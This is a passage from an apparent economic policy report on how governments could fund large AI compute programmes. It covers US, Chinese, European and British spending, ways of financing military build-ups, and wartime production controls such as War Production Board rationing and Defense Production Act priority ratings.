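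Both chambers of Congress rejected the $1.2 billion. The House bill would give the AI office nothing and raise the Office of Science's budget to $8.53 billion. The Senate's draft would allow up to about $468 million for Genesis work across three offices. At the end of November neither chamber had passed a final budget, and the department was operating at 2026 funding levels under a stopgap law due to expire on 11 December. Gil told Wilkinson that the mission was "limited by funding".

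The Energy Department has several of the conditions that led to past crash programmes. It can point to a rival, and it has a director and a programme that could use a large sum. But Congress has not been frightened enough to fund that programme at the expense of established research.

### The September 2026 order and accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an executive order on "Super Intelligence", and leading AI companies signed a safety accord. The order's main effect is to change a name. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes it as replacing the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". Agencies must use the new term in official letters, websites and reports, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026). The new term covers the AI that agencies already use, so it does not mean that the government has decided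 to build systems far more capable than humans.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page accord. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that they agreed to "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by an independent board. Trump called the pact "morally binding". TechSpot found no penalties for breaking it, and companies can apparently choose their own evaluators. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, signed it but called it only "a start".

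Under the accord, companies still control their own compute and still need investors to pay for it. This fits the policy the vice president described the same day, of working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). The administration has so far chosen to influence frontier AI without buying it, but the signatories accepted a vague reference to future "laws or regulations", so a later government could demand more.

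### Faster permits or subsidies

If companies are willing to pay, a government can help most by removing whatever is delaying them. Phillips-Robins and colleagues tested this by modelling a 100-megawatt AI data centre over a twelve-year life, changing one condition at a time and estimating how much value the site would lose. In the United States, such a site is worth roughly $10 billion to its owner.

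| Change | Estimated loss for a 100-megawatt US site |
|---|---|
| Opening one year late | $550 million |
| Electricity prices double | $441 million |
| Typical state tax breaks end | $338 million |
| Opening three months late | $178 million |
| A 20% tariff on servers from Taiwan, with buyers paying 60% of it | $172 million |
| Immediate write-offs end | $61 million |

A delay is expensive because the site could earn nearly $200 million a month at full capacity. Money already spent on construction also earns no return during the delay, and a company that trains its own models falls behind competitors. Under the model's main assumptions, electricity costs less than 5% of the site's revenue, so it matters less than people often assume.

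A permit that saved a year would therefore be worth more to the owner than a typical package of state tax breaks, and would cost the government very little. Phillips-Robins and colleagues recommend faster reviews for projects that meet conditions such as using clean power or investing in the grid. They advise governments not to spend scarce public money on "a lucrative industry".

They describe their results as tentative and trust the general pattern more than any one figure. The results depend on demand staying high. A 5% rise in revenue would add about 8.5% to the site's value, more than a one-year delay would take away. If demand weakened, a delay would cost less and power prices would matter more. A 100-megawatt site is also smaller than the sites companies now use for frontier training.

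Granting permits quickly can speed up a project only if paperwork is delaying it, and does not help a project that is waiting for a transformer to be built. It can also cause harm that does not appear in a budget, such as pollution from gas turbines beside a town. Neighbours then bear some of the burden that a subsidy would place on taxpayers.

### The case for public money

The Carnegie model measures what a data centre is worth to its owner, and a country may have other reasons to want one. Companies build where they expect the best return, which in the model is the United Arab Emirates. A site there is worth about 3.5% more than one in the United States, so the US government would have to offer about $350 million to make up the difference on a $10 billion site.

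That might be good value if the compute had military uses. Iran's military has publicly threatened OpenAI's planned data centre in the Emirates. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a long war in the region would put the Emirates 7.8% behind the United States, but a company may not plan for such a war until it starts. A government might also want spare capacity for a crisis or sites with extra protection, which commercial customers have little reason to pay for.

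Phillips-Robins and colleagues make part of this argument themselves, warning that a state without its own compute could lose access to foreign compute during a crisis, when its armed forces needed it most. Building at home only partly solves the problem, because the chips and models may still be foreign. But faster permits may not be enough for a country that private developers ignore.

Some economists would also justify subsidies by the wider benefits of AI research, but in Epoch AI's GATE model these benefits made little difference to first-year investment. The security argument is stronger, but it supports buying particular capacity that companies will not provide, not a general subsidy for data centres they are already building.

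### China

The Chinese state pays more of the cost because Chinese companies cannot simply buy the chips they want. US export controls block the most advanced ones, and China makes far fewer AI chips than the United States. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that it made 1% to 4% as many in 2025 and will make 1% to 2% as many in 2026. China had about 14% of the world's advanced AI computing clusters in 2025, compared with about three quarters in the United States.

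The same paper estimates that China has put more than $150 billion into its chip industry since 2014. China added a package worth up to $47.5 billion in 2024. The biggest US technology companies will spend more than three times that combined total on compute clusters in 2026 alone. But the Chinese money is for building an industry that can make chips without foreign help, so it should be compared with the cost of chip factories. It buys protection from sanctions even if the chips are expensive.

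Local governments in China subsidise demand for compute and for Chinese chips. Several cities, including Shanghai, give young companies vouchers that cover part of the cost of renting compute. In 2025 some provinces began cutting electricity bills by up to half for data centres that used Chinese chips, which need more power than Nvidia's for the same work. In the Carnegie model, halving power costs would be worth about $220 million to a 100-megawatt US site, and more to a site with less efficient chips.

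China has the advantage in electricity. It generated a third as much as the United States in 2000 and nearly two and a half times as much in 2024. Since 2022 a national plan has steered data centres towards western provinces with plenty of cheap energy. Officials can also override local opposition, so faster permits would help China less than the United States.

This spending has not visibly held back China's armed forces. The official defence budget has grown by roughly 7% a year in recent years and was about $245 billion in 2025, so each year's increase is around $17 billion. Outside estimates of total military spending are higher. Chip subsidies averaged about $13 billion a year over the decade or so after 2014, which is less than 0.1% of China's current GDP. We can't infer from such a small sum what China would give up in a full-scale race.

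It is also hard to know what China is responding to. American data centres add to American compute whether Amazon's shareholders or taxpayers paid for them. Chinese officials could see American companies' spending as part of a military race and respond with public money, even if Washington had no strategic AI programme.

### The European Union and Britain

The European Union has less than 5% of the world's high-performance AI compute and no company that spends as much as Amazon or Google. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for AI gigafactories, very large data centres with around 100,000 advanced chips each. At Van Nieuwerburgh's price, €20 billion would buy a little over half a gigawatt of capacity, though the Commission also hopes to attract private money.

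The programme has moved slowly. In June 2025 the Commission received 76 expressions of interest. That December it was still preparing the formal call for proposals, while OpenAI's site in Abilene was already running an estimated 100,000 Nvidia chips. The Commission then delayed the call again. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that construction had not begun on any gigafactory by June 2026.

More money would not necessarily have made the gigafactories quicker to build. A typical large AI data centre takes about 42 months from approval to operation in Germany, compared with 24 in the United States. Based on the US cost of a one-year delay, the extra 18 months would cost a 100-megawatt site about $800 million. European governments must also fund higher defence targets, which makes low-cost reforms attractive.

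Britain's spending plans have changed twice since 2023. That year the Conservative government chose Edinburgh as the site of an exascale computer, one that can perform at least 10¹⁸ calculations a second. In August 2024 the new Labour government cancelled the £800 million project, along with £500 million for other AI computing, because its predecessor had not set the money aside. Ten months later it promised up to £750 million for a new supercomputer in Edinburgh.

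The second promise amounts to about $1 billion, or 0.025% of British GDP. At Van Nieuwerburgh's price for an AI campus, that would buy about 25 megawatts. The money could be very useful to British scientists and would let the government run some sensitive work on a public machine, but it would not pay for a frontier training programme.

Britain relies mainly on private investors for larger sites, and since 2025 it has offered them "AI growth zones" with faster planning and better access to power. Carnegie estimates that a typical project takes about 34 months. A grid connection takes roughly three years in Scotland and can take five or more elsewhere in Britain.

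## What gives way in the public finances

A government that pays for compute itself can raise taxes, borrow, let prices rise or cut other programmes. Each choice puts the cost on different people. A programme costing $330 billion a year, or 1% of US GDP, is large enough to show these differences.

### Taxes, borrowing, inflation and cuts

If taxes covered the whole programme, the average American household would pay about $2,500 more a year. Today's taxpayers would bear the cost and spend less on other things, which would free workers and materials for the programme.

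Borrowing passes much of the cost to later taxpayers. If the government borrowed the full $330 billion every year at 4% interest, and borrowed to pay the interest as well, after ten years this borrowing would add about $4 trillion to its debt and nearly $160 billion to its annual interest bill.

Government borrowing can make it harder for companies to borrow. *Defense Spending* (2026), a chapter of the International Monetary Fund's April 2026 outlook, covers 4.6 million firms in 41 countries. When a military build-up came with rising public debt, firms' investment depended more on the cash they already had, a sign that loans had become harder to get. AI companies now borrow heavily, so a government that borrowed to buy compute might slow the construction of some private data centres.

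Economists usually advise governments to borrow for a temporary increase in spending and to rely more on taxes for a lasting one. *How to Finance Europe's Military Buildup* (Marzian and Trebesch, 2025) explains that the aim is to keep tax rates steady, because a short period of very high taxes does more damage than a long period of slightly higher ones. By this rule, a government could reasonably borrow for one huge training run, but it should pay for inference and replacement chips mostly through taxes.

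In *Guns and Growth*, Ilzetzki (2025) of the London School of Economics favours borrowing at first, even for a permanent build-up, because military equipment is durable. His argument is about defence in general and is weaker for chips. If a government used a 30-year bond to buy chips, it would scrap them after about five years, and taxpayers would keep paying for them for another 25.

A government can pay for a programme through inflation without any vote on it. Keynes explained how in 1940, and the economics blog Mainly Macro (2025) applies his argument to Europe's rearmament. When everyone already has work, making more weapons means making fewer other goods. If people still try to buy as much as before, prices rise until they can't. Keynes wanted higher taxes to prevent this.

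Lenders lose too, since inflation reduces the value of what the government owes them. The IMF found that prices rose by an average of 3.6% after peacetime build-ups, relative to periods without one, and that the rise faded after a few years. The public holds more than $30 trillion of US federal debt, so an unexpected rise of that size would cost holders over $1 trillion in purchasing power.

War scares can raise prices before any shortage appears. When the Korean War began, Americans rushed to buy durable goods because they expected rationing, according to Ilzetzki. Prices jumped, then fell when no rationing came. During the Vietnam War, inflation rose from under 2% to 6% by 1970, but President Johnson was expanding social programmes at the same time, so the war was probably only part of the cause.

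Spending cuts fall on the people who use the programmes that lose funding. The IMF found that when governments paid for defence build-ups mainly through cuts, non-defence spending, excluding interest, fell by more than 20% in real terms within three years. About half of that fall came from social protection, health and education. In advanced economies, social spending fell less, by 7%.

### How governments have paid for past build-ups

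Two large datasets cover the financing of military build-ups. Johannes Marzian and Christoph Trebesch of the Kiel Institute, a German economic research centre, assembled one from budgets going back to 1870. The IMF's dataset covers a shorter period but far more countries.

| | Marzian and Trebesch | IMF |
|---|---|---|
| Build-ups | 113 | 215 |
| Countries | 22 | 164 |
| Period | 1870–2020, without the world wars | 1946–2024 |
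| Typical rise in military spending | 1.5% of GDP | 2.7% of GDP |
| Typical length | 5 years | just over 2.5 years |

Marzian and Trebesch found that governments relied on deficits and higher taxes and rarely cut other spending, which on average kept growing. The larger the build-up, the more governments borrowed.

Tax increases that accompanied military build-ups often lasted. *Guns and butter* (Marzian and Trebesch, 2025), a later paper that includes the world wars, found that tax rates and revenues remained high for 15 years or more. The Kiel Institute's *Rearming for deterrence and war* (2025) puts average tax revenue 20% to 30% above its original level more than a decade after a build-up began, and top tax rates about 15 percentage points higher. Governments were growing for much of this period anyway, so rearmament may not explain the whole rise.

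The IMF found that spending cuts were more common. Deficits were the main source of money in 39% of the build-ups it studied, higher revenue in 35% and spending cuts in 26%. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook, April 2026* (2026) also reports that borrowing covers roughly two-thirds of a typical increase in spending. These figures are compatible because the percentages count build-ups by their largest source of money, while the two-thirds is a share of the money spent.

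Much of the difference between the two datasets probably comes from the countries they cover. Emerging and developing economies account for 88% of the IMF's build-ups, and many of them can't borrow as cheaply as the United States. Marzian and Trebesch's results are probably the better guide to what Washington would do.

A compute programme would be small by these standards. The IMF counts a build-up only if military spending rises by at least 1% of GDP, so Epoch AI's national project, at 0.8%, would not qualify. *Defense Spending* (Balima, Bebee and colleagues, 2026), the technical annex to the IMF chapter, repeated the analysis with a 0.5% threshold and found 403 build-ups. These were again financed mainly by deficits, especially in the first years.

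The United States paid for the Korean War mostly through taxes. Marzian and Trebesch report that the average tax rate on capital rose by more than 10 percentage points to 62%, and the rate on labour rose from 16% to 20%. They cite the economist Lee Ohanian, who found that Americans would have been better off if the government had borrowed more.

They cite Britain in the 1930s as a warning against too much caution. Its public debt was above 150% of GDP, and the Treasury repeatedly vetoed military requests in order to keep the budget balanced. Nazi Germany borrowed heavily and kept part of the debt out of its budget by paying arms makers in "Mefo bills", IOUs from a front company that the central bank stood ready to cash. A modern government could also keep much of the cost of compute out of its budget by guaranteeing companies' loans.

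Marzian and Trebesch conclude that budget rules should not stand in the way of defence. That is good advice when the threat is real, as it was in 1939. But the missile gap feared in 1960 did not exist, and a government that had borrowed to close it would have taken on debt unnecessarily.

### How much the rest of the economy gives up

A $330 billion programme can cost the rest of the economy less than $330 billion if it puts idle workers and factories to use, because total output then grows. Economists call the rise in GDP for each extra dollar of government spending the multiplier.

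Estimates of the multiplier vary widely. The IMF's average for defence is close to 1. Ilzetzki gives 0.6 as the low end of the usual range and reports an estimate of 1.5 from a comparison of military contracts across US states. Shawn Kantor and Alexander Whalley put the multiplier for the space race at about 0.3, according to Florida State University (2026), where Kantor teaches.

| Multiplier | Extra output from $330 billion | Effect on the rest of the economy |
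|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | $99 billion | loses $231 billion |
| 0.6 | $198 billion | loses $132 billion |
| 1 | $330 billion | no change |
| 1.5 | $495 billion | gains $165 billion |

The multiplier of 1.5 is probably too high for a national programme. It comes from comparing states, which all have the same interest rates and federal taxes, so it leaves out the harm done when both go up. A compute programme would also buy many of its chips abroad, and the IMF finds smaller multipliers in countries that import more of their weapons.

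The IMF simulated a European defence build-up similar in size to a compute programme, starting at 1% of GDP in 2026 and reaching 1.3% by 2030. Governments borrow the money at first, then gradually cover the cost with other measures. The multiplier is about 0.8, and public debt rises by almost 2% of GDP by 2030. If governments cover the cost immediately, the multiplier falls to 0.7. But the simulation assumes that 80% of the money goes on running costs such as pay, whereas a compute programme would spend mostly on equipment.

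Even if GDP rises by the full cost, some people lose out. Ilzetzki cites evidence that higher government spending lowers wages, but also research finding that Cold War military spending helped low-skilled workers and reduced inequality. A data centre needs few such workers once it is built, so a compute programme would probably do less for them.

### What military research gives back

Supporters of a large programme can argue that it would partly pay for itself by producing new technology. *The Intellectual Spoils of War* (Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, 2019) provides the best evidence for this. It followed 26 industries across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, for 23 years, and French firms from 1980 to 2015. To separate cause from coincidence, it used changes in national defence research caused by wars and politics, which affect aerospace far more than textiles.

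When government research funding in an industry rose by 10%, companies increased their own research spending by 5% to 6%. In American aerospace in 2002, about $3 billion of defence research led to an estimated $1.9 billion of extra private research.

US defence research grew by a third between 2001 and 2004, after the September 11 attacks, but Moretti and colleagues estimate that this added only 0.005 percentage points to yearly productivity growth. They caution that they did not compare defence research with other ways to encourage innovation.

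The results from Moretti and colleagues may not carry over to AI. Public research can push out private research when both need the same scarce inputs, and frontier AI depends on a small number of researchers and on chips that companies already compete for. Secrecy could limit the benefits further. Any benefits that do spread may also reach rivals, since the same study found that research funding in one country raised private research in the same industry abroad.

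The space race is the closest precedent, and its wider economic benefits seem to have been small. In *Moonshot*, Kantor and Whalley (2023) used declassified CIA reports on Soviet space technology to identify the skills the race would require. They searched patents from before 1958 to find the American counties and industries that already had those skills, and compared their later growth with growth elsewhere.

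*Moonshot* (Kantor and Whalley, 2025) reports that NASA's contractors often increased employment and investment by 35% to 50%, but nearby firms and other industries showed little sign of becoming more productive. Its published abstract calls the economic effects "only modest". The research covers manufacturing, so it could have missed benefits elsewhere. The multiplier is also uncertain. It was 1.6 in the 2023 draft, but Florida State reported 0.3 after publication.

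Ilzetzki is more optimistic, estimating that a temporary rise in military spending of 1% of GDP could raise long-run productivity by 0.25% through research and production experience. For the United States, that would be worth about $80 billion a year. The federal government, which collects roughly 17% of GDP in tax, would receive about $14 billion of that, barely enough to pay 4% interest on the $330 billion originally spent.

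The European Stability Mechanism, the euro area's rescue fund, estimates a higher return. Up to 53 cents of each extra euro spent on defence eventually comes back to governments if they buy from euro-area suppliers and the productivity gains spread. Without those gains, about 25 cents comes back. Taxpayers would still have to pay the remaining 47 to 75 cents.

### The Soviet Union and China

Governments that do not answer to voters have diverted far more. The Soviet Union carried a very heavy defence burden for decades, though its exact size is unknown. Until 1976 the CIA estimated it at 6% to 8% of national output. It then raised the estimate to 11% to 13%, because its analysts had learned that Soviet factories used far more resources than they had assumed to make the weapons they had already counted.

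The official Soviet defence budget for 1988 was about 20 billion roubles, or a little over 2% of output. In 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev admitted to 77 billion, or more than 8%. CIA estimates for the 1980s were mostly between 15% and 17%, and some outside economists thought the true figure was 25% or more. The CIA and these economists disagreed about the size of the Soviet economy as well as the cost of the weapons.

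Soviet consumers bore much of this cost. Planners gave weapons plants first claim on good steel, machine tools and engineers, so consumers felt the burden more through shoddy goods and empty shops than through visible taxes. Economists still disagree about how much this burden contributed to the Soviet collapse.

China continued its nuclear weapons and missile programmes through the famine of 1959 to 1961, which killed tens of millions of people. The Soviet Union withdrew its advisers in 1960, and the following year Chinese leaders argued over whether to slow the work. Nie Rongzhen, the marshal in charge, wanted to continue. Chen Yi, the foreign minister, said China should have the bomb even if people had to pawn their trousers. Mao sided with them, and China tested a bomb in October 1964.

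Mao's Great Leap Forward, not the bomb programme, caused the famine by taking farmers from the fields and grain from the villages. But China went on exporting grain in 1959 and 1960, partly to pay for Soviet equipment. John Lewis and Xue Litai's *China Builds the Bomb* (1988) estimates that the bomb cost roughly 10 billion yuan over ten years. That was a little under 1% of GDP a year, about the share Cotra assumed a rich country would spend on a training run.

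### Aid, public services and the new defence targets

Democracies are now trying to raise defence spending quickly, before any large public AI programme has begun. In June 2025, NATO members agreed to spend 5% of GDP by 2035, with 3.5% of GDP for core defence and 1.5% for related needs such as protecting networks and supporting innovation. Some spending on compute might therefore count. *Wars Impose Lasting Economic Costs, While More Defense Spending Means Hard Choices* (Balima, Lagerborg and Weaver, 2026) compares the increase this requires with the IMF's figure for a typical build-up, 2.7% of GDP. Scroll.in reported that Poland's finance minister defended the target but admitted that it "is a lot".

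In February 2025 the British government said it would raise defence spending from 2.3% to 2.5% of GDP by 2027 and cut foreign aid from 0.5% to 0.3% of national income, which almost exactly offsets the increase. The people who lose most from the aid cut live abroad and can't vote in British elections. The cut is also unusual, since Marzian and Trebesch found that spending on foreign affairs usually held up or grew during past military build-ups.

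Britain can't fund much more defence spending by cutting aid. Abolishing the rest of the aid budget would provide less than a third of the money needed to raise core defence spending from 2.5% to 3.5% of GDP.

Some European economists would rather governments borrow jointly. The Kiel Institute's *Joint defense bonds strengthen Europe's security for tomorrow* (2026) proposes about €2 trillion of shared debt over ten years for AI, cyber defence, satellites and similar technology. That is around 1% of the European Union's GDP a year, though only part of it would go to AI.

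In April 2026 the White House asked Congress for $500 billion more for defence and a 10% cut in non-defence discretionary spending (Erickson and Jones, 2026, *Trump's budget proposes massive defense spending with 10% cut to other programs*). Discretionary spending is the part of the budget that Congress sets each year. It excludes pensions, most health care and interest on the debt.

Non-defence discretionary spending is a little over $700 billion, so the cut would save roughly $70 billion, about a seventh of the increase for defence. The White House did not publish a forecast of the deficit, which was already about $1.85 trillion. Funding a $330 billion compute programme entirely through cuts to non-defence discretionary spending would take nearly half of that spending.

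Congress had not enacted the cut by the end of November, and the House bill would raise the Energy Department's science budget, which the White House wanted to reduce. Democrats take control of both chambers in January and oppose many of the cuts, so the full 10% cut looks unlikely.

### What lenders and voters will accept

Governments already have high debt. The IMF's *Fiscal Monitor, April 2026* (2026) puts world public debt at just under 94% of GDP in 2025 and projects that it will reach 100% by 2029. The US government already spends about $1 trillion a year on interest, roughly as much as on defence. It can still borrow, but if the interest rate on all its debt rose by one percentage point, the extra interest would eventually cost about as much each year as the whole $330 billion programme.

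Few politicians want to cut popular programmes to fund other spending. *Beware the Costs of the Global Rearmament Boom*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, notes this reluctance even as European military spending rose by 14% in 2025. The IMF warns that cuts to social spending could lead to discontent and unrest. The United States has often avoided choosing between military and social spending. *The Fiscal Legacy of War* (Granese, Pistoresi and Salsano, 2025) found that since 1945 US military spending and payments to households have risen together in downturns, usually funded by borrowing.

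Electricity bills could turn voters against a compute programme sooner than the debt does, because households would see the increase every month. If demand from data centres raised the average US price by one cent a kilowatt-hour, customers would pay about $40 billion more a year, none of which would appear in the federal budget. That is more than twice the annual cost of powering a trillion-dollar stock of chips.

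The law firm WilmerHale reports in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) that candidates of both parties campaigned on such bills and on jobs lost to AI in the November 2026 midterm elections. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) that AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures. Voters have therefore made data centres a political risk, but they have not yet had to choose between AI and their own benefits. A military scare could make voters more willing to pay, as the Korean War did.

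### Paying to make AI safer

A compute programme might also compete for money with efforts to make AI less dangerous. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones argues that those efforts alone could justify spending at least 1% of GDP a year. He starts from the roughly $10 million that US policymakers are willing to spend to save one life. At that value, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, slightly more than a year's GDP per head. Spread over 20 years, that is about 5% of GDP a year.

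Jones also points to Covid-19. He estimates that the United States gave up economic activity worth about 4% of GDP to deal with a risk of death of roughly 0.3%. Many experts think the risk of catastrophe from AI over the next decade or two is at least that large.

His model gives 1% of GDP or more in most of the cases he tried, even with no value placed on future generations. The average was 8%, according to a column in the Indian newspaper DT Next. The result depends heavily on whether spending would reduce the risk. If it could remove only a fifth of the 1% risk, the amount given by the simple calculation falls from 5% of GDP to 1%, and if nobody knows how to reduce the risk, it falls to zero.

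Jones's figure is for reducing risk, so it supports buying compute only where the compute makes AI safer, for example when it is used to test models before release. If a military race made AI more dangerous, a government that spent 1% of GDP on the race would have reason to spend more on safety as well.

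## Competition for power, chips, materials and workers

Congress can approve $330 billion in an afternoon, but manufacturers need years to expand a turbine factory, and an apprentice takes about four years to become an electrician. A government that tried to spend the money faster than these supplies could grow would have to take turbines and electricians from other users. The United States had this problem across its whole economy in 1942, and the officials who dealt with it left detailed records.

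### The feasibility dispute

After Pearl Harbor, the Army, the Navy and the Maritime Commission each ordered what they thought they needed, and the total soon exceeded what the country could make. In January 1942, President Roosevelt put a new agency, the War Production Board, in charge of industry. Robert Nathan chaired its Planning Committee, and the economist Simon Kuznets led the committee's research. *The size of the U.S. armed forces during World War II* (Edelstein, 2001) describes how the two men used gross national product, then a very new measure, to test the war plans. They compared the cost of the orders with what the economy could produce while leaving civilians a tolerable standard of living.

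According to the Civilian Production Administration's *Minutes of the Planning Committee of the War Production Board* (1946), the committee estimated in February 1942 that the United States could produce $40 billion of munitions and war construction that year, out of a national income of $105 billion to $110 billion. The armed services had already scheduled $47 billion. Donald Nelson, the head of the Board, decided to aim for the higher figure anyway.

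The excess orders delayed one another. According to *Full Tide of War*, part of an official history, scores and perhaps hundreds of production lines stopped briefly that summer and autumn because materials had run out. Some shipyards held steel they could not use for 18 months while the Navy urgently needed escort ships. Nathan thought unnecessary construction was the biggest waste, because it used steel and workers to build factories that would then have too little metal to work with.

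In October Kuznets proposed a limit of $75 billion for 1943, compared with a target of $97 billion that included orders left over from 1942. He calculated that aircraft, merchant ships and aid to allies would take $49 billion, so protecting them would mean cutting everything else from $48 billion to $26 billion. General Brehon Somervell, who ran the Army's supply, objected strongly. According to the Hoover Institution's review of a book on the dispute, the Undersecretary of War and the Navy's head of procurement sided with him. HistoryNet reports that after about two weeks of argument, the military conceded that its targets "ought not be far in front of estimated maximum production".

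In November the Joint Chiefs of Staff cut the services' 1943 programme from $92.9 billion to $80.1 billion.

| Part of the programme | Change |
|---|---|
| Ground army | −$3.9 billion |
| Aircraft | −$3.7 billion |
| Navy | −$3.0 billion |
| Aid to allies through the Army | −$2.0 billion |
| Military construction | −$1.0 billion |
| Other | +$0.8 billion |

Kuznets was pleased but pointed out that the Joint Chiefs had cut the ground army most and had barely reduced some of the items that were hardest to make. They had even raised the target for merchant ships.

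Cutting the ground army's equipment probably reduced military strength less than the table suggests, because equipment that could not be shipped overseas was of little immediate use. Each soldier sent overseas needed about ten tons of cargo space, and the committee's staff estimated that the available ships could support only about 2.5 million soldiers abroad by the end of 1943. Adding the soldiers needed at home gave an army of 5.1 million, but the plan was for 7.8 million. The other 2.7 million men would be neither fighting nor making weapons, though Kuznets allowed that there might be military reasons for the larger army.

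In 1942 industry produced about 10% more than the economists had thought possible, according to *Full Tide of War*, but still far less than the services had ordered.

An AI programme costing 1% of GDP would be far below this kind of limit. Kuznets's $75 billion was about 60% of the national income that the committee expected for 1943. But Fred Searls, another member of the committee, warned that overall totals hid worse shortages of particular items. In October 1942 the country was 26% short of copper and 14% short of aluminium. A government planning an AI programme would have to check for shortages of turbines, transformers and electricians one at a time.

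### How priority ratings lost their force

The government first tried to manage shortages by giving each contract a priority rating and requiring manufacturers to fill the higher-rated orders first. According to Landon-Lane and Rockoff (1996), in *The Paradox of Planning*, this stopped working because officials didn't want the blame for late projects and tended to give every contract the top rating, A-1. Contractors could also rate the orders they placed with their own suppliers, and they did the same. Soon an A-1 rating gave a contractor little more than permission to look for materials.

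In November 1941 the government split the A-1 rating into ten grades, from A-1-a to A-1-j, and later it added higher ratings, up to AAA. Each new top rating helped only until too many orders had it. A factory can move top-rated orders straight to the front if they make up a tenth of its orders, but if they make up four fifths, most of them have to wait behind other top-rated orders.

A queue also does nothing to limit how much people order. In 1942 the War Production Board tried deciding how much material each large factory could buy, but it did not have the staff to do this for some 10,000 contractors. In November Ferdinand Eberstadt, an investment banker who had joined the Board, announced the Controlled Materials Plan. It rationed only steel, copper and aluminium, and it worked in five steps:

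1. Each "claimant agency", such as the War Department or the Maritime Commission, estimated how much of each metal its programmes needed.
2. The Board compared the total with the expected supply.
3. The Board's Requirements Committee gave each agency a fixed amount.
4. Each agency adjusted its programmes to fit and divided its metal among its main contractors.
5. The contractors passed shares on to their suppliers, with numbers that worked like ration tickets at the mills.

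The plan began with seven claimant agencies and had fourteen by the summer of 1943, when the U.S. Naval Institute (1943) described it. Almost every weapon contained at least one of the three metals, so the Board could hold back a whole programme by limiting its metal. That also freed the machine tools and workers the programme would have used. In one quarter, the agencies asked for 19.6 million short tons of carbon steel, 27.5% more than the expected supply, and the Board allotted 16.9 million.

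Landon-Lane and Rockoff argue that the plan came too late to cause the great rise in weapons production in 1943, though many historians credit it with that rise. By July 1943, when the plan became compulsory, munitions output was already at 86% of its wartime peak. That summer the agencies passed on only about 93% of their carbon steel to contractors, which suggests that steel was no longer very scarce. Landon-Lane and Rockoff think production had been slow mainly because factories take time to build.

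The monthly figures make it unlikely that the plan caused the rise. They are weaker evidence about the cut in targets, which came eight months before the plan became compulsory and may well have helped. Either way, rationing only divides up existing transformers, and any increase in supply has to come from factories whose construction began earlier.

### How the Manhattan Project got to the front

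The Manhattan Project's official priority rating in July 1942 was AA-3, the same as other war construction, according to the history by the Manhattan District (1947), the Army organisation that built the bomb. A higher rating would have drawn attention to the project. In September its commander, General Leslie Groves, received permission to assign AAA, the highest rating, to any item he could not otherwise get in time. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *James B. Conant's Interview*, Conant, a chemist who helped lead the work, called the AAA rating one of the project's turning points.

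Early in 1943 the Manhattan Project needed $5 million of equipment from General Electric, but 80% of the company's orders already carried an AA-1 priority rating. The project's lower AA-3 rating was useless there, so it raised its order to AAA, the highest rating.

The project issued AAA ratings for just over $77 million of goods, about 4% of its total cost through 1945. Even so, it accounted for 41% of all AAA ratings by value in the five months from October 1944, nearly twice as much as the rest of the Army. The rating worked partly because so few other orders had it.

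The project also had other ways of getting what it needed:

- It borrowed about 14,700 tons of silver from the Treasury to wind its magnets, because using copper would have interfered with making shells.
- The War Production Board ordered the public power agency in the north-west to supply the Hanford plutonium plant before any other customer in an emergency, whatever its contracts. The emergency never came.
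- When a supplier fell behind in 1944, the Board ordered about 300 machinists to be moved from the company's main factory to the plant making the project's equipment.
- The project collected about 4,000 second-hand machine tools. It stationed an officer in a closing aircraft factory to stop anyone else from taking the ones it wanted.

The Manhattan District was describing its own conduct, so it had good reason to play down how much it disturbed other work. But even by its own account, the project took machinists from other work and used silver in place of copper, which the shell programme needed. A modern programme would face similar choices.

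### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War. Title I lets the government have its orders filled first, and Title III lets it pay companies to expand production. The Act also let the president seize property, set wages and prices, settle labour disputes and control consumer credit, but Congress let those powers expire in 1953, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense.

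Title I has two ratings for orders, DO and DX. A company must fill a DO order before unrated orders, and a DX order before all others. According to the policy site PolicyRisk, a company with a rated order has to pass the rating on to its suppliers, and refusing a valid order can be a crime. Companies usually fill orders with the same rating by delivery date. Most military orders are rated only DO. In 2024 the U.S.-China Commission recommended a DX rating for AI.

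Suppose a factory makes ten transformers a month. Shipyards and missile plants have DO-rated orders for four, and power companies have unrated orders for six. An AI programme then orders eight. The table assumes the AI order is due last among orders with the same rating.

| Rating of the AI order | AI programme gets | Shipyards and missile plants get | Power companies get |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4 | 6 |
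| DO | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| DX | 8 | 2 | 0 |

With a DO rating, the AI programme takes transformers only from the power companies. With a DX rating, it also takes two from the armed forces. The Pentagon could protect the shipyards by giving them a DX rating too, but that would repeat the mistake of 1941. The factory makes ten transformers in all three cases.

A DX rating would also have limited reach. US law cannot compel a chip factory in Taiwan or South Korea to put American orders first, and Title I does not cover employment contracts. The government could not use the rating to order electricians to leave shipyards for data center projects, although contractors could offer them higher pay.

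The president can currently use Title I when he considers it necessary or appropriate for national defence. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the material must also be scarce and essential to defence, and the government must have no other way to get it without seriously disrupting the civilian market. A bill that a House committee approved 41 to 0 in April would also require a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency, so a president who wanted to use Title I to speed up an AI programme would have to declare an emergency first.

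Most of the Defense Production Act was due to expire on 30 September 2026. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026) announced new Title III money on 8 October, so at least some of the Act was still in use. It is less clear whether agencies could still issue new ratings. According to the law firm Haynes Boone, they could not do so during a lapse in autumn 2025, although they could arguably still place rated orders under some existing contracts.

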